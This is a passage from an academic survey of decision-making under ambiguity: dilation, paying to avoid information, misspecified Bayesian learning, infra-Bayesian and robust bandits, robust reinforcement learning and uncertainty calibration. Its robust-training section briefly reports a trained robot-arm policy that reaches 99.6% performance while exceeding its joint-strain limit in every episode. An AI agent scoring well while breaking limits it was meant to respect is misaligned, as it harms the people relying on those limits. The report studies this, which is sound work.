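Another objection concerns learning. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, discuss a case from the philosopher Roger White. One coin is fair and has heads and tails. A second coin has a black side and a grey side, and the agent knows nothing about its bias. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and then reports either "match" (heads with black or tails with grey) or "mismatch" (heads with grey or tails with black).

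Let *b* be the probability of black, and suppose the tosses are independent. The probability of heads with black is *b*/2 and that of tails with grey is (1 − *b*)/2, so a match has a total probability of 1/2. After hearing "match", the agent's probability for heads should be

(*b*/2) / (1/2) = *b*,

and after "mismatch" it should be 1 − *b*. A Bayesian who gives black a probability of 1/2 still gives heads 1/2 after either report. An agent whose set includes every value of *b* from 0 to 1 began with exactly 1/2 for heads, and either report leaves it with the whole interval from 0 to 1. This is an extreme case of dilation.

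White and several others consider dilation a refutation of imprecise probabilities. Before the report, the agent knows that the coin is fair. It also knows that the report will leave it better informed but with no definite opinion about how the coin landed. One widely accepted principle requires an agent to match its beliefs to known chances, and another requires it to defer to the beliefs it knows it will hold when it has more evidence. The agent breaks the second principle if it keeps its probability of 1/2, and the first if it adopts the whole interval before the report.

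A good reply is that the report is relevant to the fair coin unless *b* is exactly 1/2. If the agent knew that *b* was 90%, "match" should raise its probability for heads to 90%, and "mismatch" should lower it to 10%. An agent that doesn't know *b* can't tell how far the report should move its probability, or in which direction. The agent also still knows that the coin is fair, because under every distribution in its set, the two reports are equally likely and the probabilities of heads that follow them, *b* and 1 − *b*, average 1/2. The two later states have the same range of probabilities, but they differ because a distribution that gives heads 90% after one report gives it 10% after the other.

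Eva and Stern show that the puzzle arises even without sets of probabilities. They consider an agent that has no numerical beliefs and only makes comparisons, such as being at least as confident in heads as in tails. Suppose it is equally confident in heads and tails, but declines to compare black with grey because it has no evidence about them. After it learns "match", it knows that heads goes with black and tails with grey, so it can be equally confident in heads and tails only if it is also equally confident in black and grey. It must therefore either lose its opinion about the first coin or form one about the second that it previously had no grounds for. Eva and Stern prove that some loss of opinion follows from quite weak rules for comparing confidence. Anyone who distinguishes having no opinion from being evenly balanced will therefore face something like dilation, whether or not they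 use credal sets.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Even if dilation is the correct response to the evidence, it can leave an agent worse off. Jack Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected value. Evidence is *free* if getting it uses up nothing of value and does not change how good any outcome is. Learning the murderer's name before reading a detective novel is not free, because it can make the novel less enjoyable.

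Bradley and Steele explain the proof with two urns of ten marbles each. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Suppose the agent believes that urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and that urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white.

| | Expected value if the urn is X | Expected value if the urn is Y | Average |
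|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't know which urn the coin selected has to choose a whole row, and the better row averages 1. If it learns the urn first, it can take the better entry in each column, 2.2 and 0, which average 1.1. In general, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is the expected value of action *j* given evidence *k*, multiplied by the probability of that evidence, then

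Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*),

because taking the best action for each piece of evidence is at least as good as taking one action for all of them.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the urns hold 10 black and 10 white marbles between them. Before it learns which urn the marble comes from, the probability of black is exactly 1/2 and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent would then refuse the bet and get 0. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning the urn.

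A drone could end up in the same position. Suppose its motors came from one of two equally large batches, and the drone knows that the crash probabilities for the two batches average 5%, but doesn't know either one. Each could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. At 5%, flying is worth 4.5 points. If the drone read the batch number, its crash probability would widen to the full range, flying could be worth as little as −1, and it would wait. A maxmin drone would therefore give up as much as 4.5 points to avoid reading the batch number.

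Oddly, learning is worthwhile under each distribution in the set, taken alone. Bradley and Steele picture the set as a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and another that they are all in urn Y. Each would like to know which urn it is, because each would then take the bet for one urn and refuse it for the other. But the committee decides by the worst case, so it will refuse the bet whichever urn it hears about. Since the members know this, they all prefer that the committee remain ignorant.

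Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits seeking free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the committee may do what any given member thinks best, so no member can be sure that learning will turn out worse. Maximality may also permit paying to avoid the evidence, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for an agent with incomplete preferences can do better. But the difficulty with Elga's bets also arises here. If a program always declines a bet that it can't rank against doing nothing, it can predict that it will get 0 after learning the urn, and every member of its set will favour paying to avoid the evidence. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) suggests that agents with imprecise beliefs value evidence in another sense, by deferring to their better-informed selves.

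### Abandoned plans

Information can also lead an agent to drop a plan it has just made. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) demonstrate this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* with an urn that has the same proportions as Ellsberg's. If the urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, and a winning bet pays 10, a maxmin agent plans to bet on "blue or yellow". After the draw, someone announces that the marble is not yellow, and the agent may change its bet.

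| Bet | Lowest expected value before the announcement | Lowest expected value after it |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Blue or yellow | 6.7 | 0 |

If the agent updates each distribution by Bayes's rule, red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and blue has one between 0 and 2/3. The agent therefore switches to "red or yellow". The bet on "blue or yellow" had been safe because any shortage of blue marbles meant more yellow ones, but after the announcement, extra yellow marbles no longer make up for missing blue ones.

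An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can end up worse off whatever the colour of the marble. It may pay a small fee to keep "blue or yellow" available, then switch to "red or yellow", which it could have had without the fee.

An agent that does foresee the switch avoids this loss, but it would pay up to 3.3 not to hear the announcement. Bradley and Steele describe a general result that extends this problem beyond the maxmin rule. If an agent can rank all its options but violates the independence axiom strongly enough to reverse a preference, it will pay to avoid information in some decision.

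Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider address this problem by restricting the sets of distributions. They require the set to be rectangular with respect to the order in which information arrives, which means that if one distribution gives the probability of an announcement and another gives the beliefs that follow it, their combination must also be in the set. The set for Ellsberg's urn fails this test. A distribution with no blue marbles gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. One with no yellow marbles gives red a probability of 1/3 after that announcement. Together they give red a probability of 1/9, although everybody knows it is 1/3.

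The theory can exclude such announcements, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't decide which information to consider. Alternatively, a designer can enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The probability of red would then run from 1/9 to 1, "blue or yellow" would guarantee nothing, and the agent would prefer "red or yellow" from the beginning. This makes the agent consistent only by discarding the one thing it knew for certain about the marbles. The robust Bellman equation loses information in the same way, since it assumed a storm on both legs of the drone's trip when there was only one.

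A second remedy is to make a plan and keep to it, as defenders of *resolute choice* recommend. The agent bets on blue after hearing "not yellow" because it planned to. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such an agent lets past spending affect its choices. Suppose the agent starts with a choice between betting on red and betting on blue, and can pay a fee before the draw to have yellow win as well.

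- If the fee is 3, paying it and planning to bet on blue guarantees an average of 3.7, which is better than the 3.3 from betting on red without it. The agent pays, and bets on blue if the marble is not yellow.
- If the fee is 4, paying it would guarantee only 2.7. The agent keeps its money, and bets on red if the marble is not yellow.

Once the agent has heard "not yellow", it has the same evidence in both cases, and the difference between betting on red and betting on blue is also the same. Elga objects that Sally's plan makes her treat bet B differently because of an earlier bet that no longer matters, much like letting costs she can't recover affect a decision. Defenders of resolute choice reply that agents who keep their plans get more of what they want overall. Planning can also require more computation, because a planner may have to prepare for every possible announcement, while a Bayesian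 can wait and work out its response to the one that comes.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose a third remedy, in which the agent, when it updates, discards the distributions that would make it abandon its plan. With a fee of 3, it discards those that gave blue a probability below about 1/6. It then puts the probability of blue between 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the agent that didn't pay puts it between 0 and 2/3 after the same announcement. The agent's beliefs about the marble therefore depend on what it had planned to do. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent to its plan without discarding these distributions, but the agent's choice then also depends on a payoff from yellow that it can no longer receive.

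Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask why an outcome that can no longer happen should affect a decision. A person who has just heard the announcement would find this hard to answer. A designer has a better answer, because they choose the agent's rule before anyone draws a marble, when the plan to bet on blue has the higher guarantee. A designer who cares about that guarantee has good reason to build an agent that keeps its plans, even if some of its later choices look strange in isolation.

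### What people choose

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after having the analysis explained. They think that people who make Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to learn that the same preferences can lead them to pay to avoid information or to act on costs they can't recover. In the published version of their article, *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), they attribute these choices to a misplaced suspicion that the odds are rigged. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Nehring agrees that models of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he argues that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, which depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

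Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested whether a dislike of ambiguity explains the choices. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red. Another held 100 balls, green or yellow in an unknown proportion. The 27 subjects could win $10 by betting on white from the first urn, or on green or yellow from the second. Before betting, they would see two draws from the second urn, with each ball replaced after its draw, and they had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible pair.

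Suppose someone plans to bet on white whenever the two draws differ in colour. That gives a 49% chance of winning in those cases. A better plan is to bet on green if green came first and on yellow if yellow came first. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so if *g* is the proportion of green balls, the chance of winning is

½*g* + ½(1 − *g*) = 50%.

The order of the draws works like the fair coin that removes the ambiguity in Gilboa and Schmeidler's example, so the standard models of ambiguity aversion, including the maxmin rule, rule out betting on white after both mixed pairs. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects did so, and another chose a different plan that these models also rule out. Fifteen of those 17 said they would also have bet on white without any draws to see. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the same considerations probably lie behind Ellsberg's choices, and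 that the standard models don't capture them. The sample is small and the task is harder than Ellsberg's, but the answers about betting without draws make it less likely that the subjects were simply confused.

A larger dataset gives more mixed results. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about dividing money among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 probability of paying out, and the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two in an unknown way. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round, so each person's choices could be tested for consistency with a whole theory. Each person's score is the largest fraction their budgets can be scaled by so that the inconsistencies disappear. Someone who scores 0.9 has wasted up to 10% of their money.

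| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| The better of two alternatives for each person | 50.0% |
| Any theory in a broad class that allows several distributions | 68.2% |

Of the two alternatives in the middle row, one keeps a single distribution but drops the expected-utility formula, and the other puts separate weights on the better and worse of the two uncertain accounts. The first fitted 44.8% of the subjects better, and the second fitted 42.9% better. The second model's best-fitting weights usually implied only a mild dislike of ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues also compared the results with an otherwise identical experiment in which people knew all three probabilities. Expected utility described the choices about equally well in both, though other theories could improve on it more under ambiguity. Only 20 of the 154 people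 made choices perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function.

These results count against using Ellsberg's choices as evidence that people follow the maxmin rule, but they don't show which rule an artificial agent should follow. A designer would have no reason to copy the popular plan of betting on white after a mixed draw, because another plan does better whatever the urn contains. There is also no single human attitude to copy, since the people in the larger experiment divided almost evenly between two models. Human attitudes matter more directly if an agent acts for a particular person who dislikes ambiguity and wants it to choose accordingly. The designer would then need to know about that person and decide whether the dislike is a considered preference or a mistake the person would want the agent to avoid.

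## What caution gains and costs when the model is wrong

An agent whose choices are perfectly consistent can still lose heavily if its list of models omits the true one or its prior is far off. A cautious agent may lose less in such cases, but it forgoes some gain whenever its models were good enough.

### Where updating ends up

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that when every listed model is wrong, Bayesian updating will, under certain conditions, concentrate the posterior on the listed models closest to the truth as data accumulate. Closeness here means relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence), *R*(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the truth and *q* is the model. The theorem puts no limit on how far the closest model may be from the truth.

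Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, a 40% chance of heads and a 70% chance, and gives them equal weight.

- The relative entropy for the 40% hypothesis is ½ log(0.5/0.4) + ½ log(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020.
- For the 70% hypothesis it is ½ log(0.5/0.7) + ½ log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087.

An average toss adds this difference, 0.067, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 40%. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds are (0.24/0.21)¹⁰⁰, or about 630,000 to 1. The agent would then pay almost 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, although it is worth 50 cents.

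Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge. If the two hypotheses were 40% and 60% heads, they would be equally far from a fair coin. In 200 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 14 through chance alone, which gives odds of about 300 to 1 for the hypothesis that better fits those tosses. Later tosses will repeatedly reverse the lead, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

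*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) later extended the theorem to models too flexible to describe with a finite list of parameters. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extended it to agents whose actions affect the data they see. For these agents, the closest model depends on how often they take each action. A drone that flies only on calm days will settle on the model that best describes calm days, which may be the worst on its list for a gale.

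### Learning more slowly

If updating makes a misspecified agent too certain too fast, an obvious repair is to slow it down. *Tempered updating* raises the probability of the data to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data under the model)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 0.1, the 200 coin tosses give odds of only 3.8 to 1 for the 40% hypothesis. The agent's overall probability of heads is then 46%, which is closer to the truth than either hypothesis.

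Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that ordinary Bayesian inference can do badly on a simple task. They generated points whose true trend was a flat line at zero. Half of the points were scattered around the line, and the other half lay exactly at its midpoint. The Bayesian program could fit curves with up to 50 terms, but it assumed that the scatter was the same everywhere. The flat line was the best model available, but with 100 points the program fitted a wiggly curve that predicted new points poorly, and it overestimated its accuracy. It recovered only with far more data, and allowing up to 100 terms delayed the recovery further. When the scatter really was the same everywhere, the program did very well.

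Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, tries learning rates from 1 down to 1/256 and picks the one that would have best predicted the data, with each point predicted from those before it. In the example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their misspecified data as "evilly chosen", and they left open how often real data cause the same problem.

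Tempering has a more basic limit. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate, the learning rate makes almost no difference to the predictions, whether or not the model is correct. The agent with η = 0.1 takes 2,000 typical tosses, instead of 200, to reach odds of 630,000 to 1. If the closest model gives badly calibrated forecasts, the tempered posterior eventually will too. In small samples the learning rate can still matter a good deal.

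Slower learning doesn't help the drone, even at the start. After 15 crashes in 100 flights, with a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of the 6% model over the 2% model are still less than 4 to 1. The weighted average of the two models' crash probabilities is then 5.1%, which is further from the true 15% than the ordinary Bayesian's 6%. Slower learning changes only the weights on the two models, and no weights can bring the average above 6%.

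It is also unclear how to choose the learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen found that fitting it to the data by a standard Bayesian method failed badly on their task. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed several methods with different goals. One recent method compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model, much as Gelman and Shalizi recommend for checking models. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this method can't work for a standard Gaussian model. Every learning rate gets the same result if the amount of noise is known. If it is unknown and the agent uses a standard prior, the result doesn't depend on the data, so neither does the rate the method selects.

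### The trap bandit

The other kind of failure is a badly wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues compared how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents handle one in a *bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several *arms* and learns only from the result of the arm it chose. In their version, one arm gives 1 point 70% of the time and the other gives 1 point 30% of the time, and the agent has to find out which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 70% arm contains a trap that occasionally takes away 1,000 points.

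The reported regrets imply that the trap springs on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The arm with the trap then averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per pull, and the other arm averages 0.3.

Both kinds of agent use the same prior over which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and judges each arm by whichever kind of world is worse for that arm.

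| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent that gives the risky world a probability of α values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10α, which is more than 0.3 as long as α is below 4%. With a prior of 1%, the agent therefore keeps pulling that arm until it causes a catastrophe. The chance that this happens within 100 pulls is 63%, close to the measured rate. Choosing more randomly hardly helped. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior still met catastrophe in 64.5% of runs when it used Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the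 posterior each round and acts on it.

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never learned that the world was safe, because it could only find out by repeatedly pulling the arm it was avoiding. If these medians are typical, caution gains 600 points in a risky world and loses about 39 in a safe one, so it raises the average score when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer who knew the share of risky worlds could have given it to the Bayesian agent, so caution is most useful to a designer who has no idea whether that share is nearer 1% or 99%.

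The experiment is also narrower than the contrast between 65% and 4% suggests. Aryal and colleagues call the wrong prior misspecification, but in Hansen and Marinacci's terms it is ambiguity, because the Bayesian's hypotheses already included the risky world. They didn't test a moderate prior. A Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability of 10% would have avoided the trap once it knew which arm paid more. The problem has two arms and no changing situation to plan around, and the program handles only a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

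In a second experiment, the agents knew only that the first arm paid with a probability between 30% and 70%, that the second paid with a probability between 40% and 80%, and that these probabilities might change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points a round. A Bayesian agent with an even prior over the ranges would do the same, but one that was sure the first arm was better would not. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm however often the first paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive to exploit a switch. If there is no opponent, the agent may forgo as much as 0.3 points a round indefinitely.

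### An agent that adjusts its caution

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes an agent that becomes more cautious when its models predict badly and less cautious when they predict well. One of his examples shows why an ordinary Bayesian agent needs this adjustment. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent has only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 40% chance. Each round it can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses 1. Berk's theorem implies that the agent settles on the 40% model, because that model is closer to the truth. It then bets on tails every round, expecting to gain 0.2 each time, but loses 0.2 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by staying out.

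Lanzani's agent averages the values that the multiplier rule gives an action *a* under each of its models:

Σ μ(*q*) × min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*a*)] + λ*R*(*p*‖*q*) },

where the weights μ(*q*) follow Bayes's rule. What is new is that λ, the agent's trust in its models, depends on their record:

λ = *ct* / *L*.

Here *t* is the number of decisions so far, *c* is a positive constant, and *L* measures how badly the models fit. To find *L*, the agent takes the highest probability that any distribution at all could give the record, divides it by the highest probability that any listed model gives it, and takes the logarithm. (Lanzani's own λ is the inverse of this one.)

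With *c* = 2.6, the drone with the 2% and 6% models would behave as follows after 100 flights.

| Crashes | *L* | λ | Value of flying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | unlimited | 3.7 | fly |
| 10 | 1.2 | 218 | 1.6 | fly |
| 15 | 5.2 | 50 | −9.7 | wait |

With λ fixed at 50, the drone would have waited in all three cases. The adjustment isn't always enough, because flying loses 1 point on average when the true crash rate is 10%. With *c* = 1.5, the drone would have waited in that case too.

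Lanzani justifies this adjustment by two properties. An agent is *safe* if its long-run average payoff is at most a small margin below what it could have guaranteed, whatever the truth is. It is *consistent* if its average payoff comes within a small margin of the best possible whenever one of its models is right or very nearly right. He proves that the rule above has both properties for a suitable *c*, provided that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. He also proves that in some problems, every rule whose caution grows systematically faster or slower than this one's lacks at least one of the two properties.

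An agent that is too lenient with its models ends up trusting the closest one, as an ordinary Bayesian would. If it is too demanding, for example by dividing *L* by √*t* instead of *t*, it becomes extremely cautious over even a slight misfit. A drone this demanding would fly a route with a 7% crash rate less and less often, even though each flight would gain 2.3 points on average.

The adjustment can also make the agent alternate between stopping and acting. Suppose the drone waits after its 15 crashes. Waiting produces no surprises, so *L* stays at 5.2 while *t* grows, and trust recovers. After about 160 rounds of waiting, λ passes 130 and the drone flies again, although it has learned nothing new about the route. If the true crash rate is 15%, it will soon stop again. In the long run, it would fly in about 39% of rounds and lose an average of 2.5 points a round. With *c* = 0.2, it would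 lose only about 0.2 points a round, but it would also react more strongly to small misfits.

Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. In his example, a central bank's models miss that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The models fit well under a conservative policy, so the bank gains confidence and adopts an aggressive one. Inflation then swings in ways the models can't explain, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. He also gives an example in which caution makes a mistake worse. A buyer who doesn't realise that higher asking prices go with better goods already bids too low. Because the buyer's model fits poorly, trading looks riskier, and the buyer becomes even less willing to make a serious offer.

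His results don't cover bandit problems like the trap bandit, where the model that fits best under one action may mispredict the outcomes of another. The agent considers only the current round, so it never takes an action to learn from it.

### Learning which set is right

Kosoy and others have studied what a learner can guarantee when each hypothesis is a credal set. In an *imprecise* or *robust* bandit, every arm has its own credal set, which the agent doesn't know at the start. Each time the agent pulls an arm, an opponent chooses any distribution from that arm's set, and the outcome follows that distribution. Over *T* rounds, regret is

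*TV* − (the agent's expected total reward),

where *V* is the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis.

This standard is less demanding than the usual one. Suppose the drone can take an inland route with a crash probability between 2% and 6%, or a coastal route with one between 1% and 15%. The lower expectations are 3.4 and −6.5, so *V* is 3.4. A drone that earns 3.4 a flight has no regret, even if the coastal crash probability was 1% all season and flights there would have earned 8.9 each. By this standard, the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit also had almost no regret in the safe worlds, because 0.3 a round was the most it could guarantee with both kinds of world in one set.

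*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a result that supports using the weaker standard. When an environment can choose adversarially at every step, regret measured against the best single plan in hindsight must in some cases grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Measuring regret against the guaranteed value avoids this.

With that standard, an agent can learn about as fast as in an ordinary bandit problem. For a family of robust bandits in which the hypotheses are linear constraints, Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret over *T* rounds from growing faster than about √*T*. If we ignore constants, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. Appel and Kosoy improved how the bound depends on the number of unknown parameters. They also proved a bound of about √*T* for an agent that moves through a finite set of states over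 many episodes. The best earlier bound for that setting grew as *T*^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds.

These proofs allow the opponent to react to everything the agent has done, so they are relevant when part of the environment is too complicated to model. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe the people around it only with a set of probability distributions.

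Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a constant crash probability of 4% lies both in the set from 2% to 6% and in the wider set from 2% to 15%. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must then do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. A designer who is unsure how wide the set should be can therefore include hypotheses of several widths, and the agent can learn from experience which to use. In the trap bandit, making "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses would raise the standard in safe worlds from 0.3 to 0.7. But the agent would have to pull the dangerous arm to find out which hypothesis was true, and a bound on total regret allows some catastrophes while the agent learns.

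None of this says how long the agent needs to compute its choices. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case with a method whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In their case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls of any number of dimensions, the reward is linear in both, and unknown linear equations limit the average outcomes that the opponent can produce. Their method works roughly as follows:

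1. The agent keeps a record of the combinations of action and outcome it has met so far.
2. It picks the action with the best worst case, counting unfamiliar outcomes as less of a threat.
3. It repeats that action until the average outcome falls clearly outside the record, then adds the new combination and chooses again.

The number of updates the record needs grows only with the logarithm of *T*. A first version, which played every action for a fixed number of rounds, had a regret of about *T*^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to about √*T*, and no method can do substantially better.

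Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the actions form a many-sided solid instead of a ball, or letting the outcomes form a simplex, the shape that represents the possible probabilities of a list of separate outcomes such as "on time", "late" and "crash". In these cases, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis would have no efficient way to find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also built a case in which finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard. The problem is easier for a drone with only a few routes to choose from, because existing algorithms handle a short list of actions efficiently.

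### Robust training in practice

Designers of robots usually train neural networks with methods that are based on the robust rules but lack their guarantees. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on simulated robots and found that they often fell short on challenging tasks, even when only one thing was disturbed. But one method that also had to respect a safety limit performed better when trained with disturbances than without them.

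Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *RobustRLlib*. They trained 14 robust and 6 standard methods on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 kinds of disturbance, such as changed friction, faulty sensors and delayed commands. They converted the results to a common scale, where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. The robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points under the most severe, where both groups scored lower.

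These averages show no drop in performance like the infra-Bayesian agent's in safe worlds, although even the mildest level includes some disturbance. The comparison also partly reflects the ordinary learning algorithm that each robust method builds on. Robust methods that could train in a simulator often performed much better than their base algorithms, while most of those trained on a fixed log performed about the same as theirs.

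Methods designed for one kind of error sometimes also did best under another. A method that trains agents in simulations with varied physics did best when the physics changed, as intended, but also when commands arrived late. A method that trains an agent against an opponent that distorts its observations did best under observation errors and also under errors in carrying out its actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances on a hopping robot and a pushing arm, the strongest method of each type fell to less than half of its undisturbed score. This suggests that the methods cope poorly even with new mixtures of familiar problems.

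An agent can also score well on a task while breaking limits it was meant to respect. Two methods for opening a drawer with a robot arm both reached 99.6% performance, but one exceeded the limit on strain to the arm's joints in every episode. The other, SPiDR, stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. It adds a penalty when several models disagree about what will happen next.

### Who chooses the set

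The data can partly determine how cautious an agent should be. Lanzani's agent becomes more cautious when its model fits the data poorly, and a robust learner can find out which of several sets is right. But someone has to choose the constant *c* or the list of sets beforehand. Lanzani's proof does not give a single value of *c* for every problem, which he considers appropriate because the harm from a wrong model depends on the decision.

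A designer might try to avoid the choice by making the set as large as possible, but a larger set does not always make an agent more careful. Suppose the designer of the trap bandit adds a third kind of world, in which both arms have the trap. An agent that knows which arm pays more then compares these worst cases:

| Worlds in the set | Better-paying arm | Other arm | Choice by the maxmin rule |
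|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and risky | −9.3 | 0.3 | the other arm |
| Safe, risky and both arms trapped | −9.3 | −9.7 | the better-paying arm |

Adding the third world makes the worst cases almost equal, and the agent chooses the arm that has the trap in two of the three worlds over the arm that has it in one. The designer has to judge how likely the third world is before deciding whether to include it, even though the agent never uses probabilities for which world it is in. The designer also has to decide how many points to give up for protection, and the people who would bear the losses may want a different answer from those who would collect the points.

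## Do uncertainty measures notice that a model is wrong?

A designer who doesn't know how cautious an agent should be might have it wait whenever its models disagree or some other measure of its uncertainty is high. This is safe only if the measure rises when the models are wrong. Researchers mostly test whether the measure rises on unfamiliar inputs and whether it falls as training data accumulate, both of which are easier to observe. A measure can pass both tests and still stay low when all the models share an error.

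### Unfamiliar inputs

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested how reliable uncertainty estimates remain under distribution shift. They distorted images more and more severely and tracked each method's accuracy and *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls their study the standard demonstration that ensembles deteriorate most gradually. It adds that calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration under shift, and that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from their extra training.

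*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the test on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The deep ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated of the four methods, but it still did badly on the most severely distorted images. It was right only 57.5% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. A drone with an error that large might estimate its chance of arriving at 95% when only 74% of such flights arrive. It would calculate an expected gain of 4.5 points from flying but would lose an average of 18.6.

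Adjusting a model's confidence in advance doesn't solve this. *Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on clean data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried this on satellite-image classifiers and then added cloud to the images. The calibration error was 0.400 without the adjustment and 0.403 with it. Ensembles helped somewhat but left a large error. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

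Hofman and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison, a benchmark of 23 methods, in November 2026. They trained networks to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, then mixed in images of other things, some similar to the familiar objects and some very different. Each method's score is how often it gave an unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

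| Method | Similar but unfamiliar images | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Credal set built from an ensemble | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Credal set from one network by decalibration | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Evidential network | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| PostNet, an evidential network that estimates data density | 54.7% | 56.4% |

The ensemble beat a single network by four points on the very different images but by less than one on the similar ones. Similar images are probably the harder case for an agent too, since a drone is more likely to encounter a slightly altered landing pad than something that looks nothing like one.

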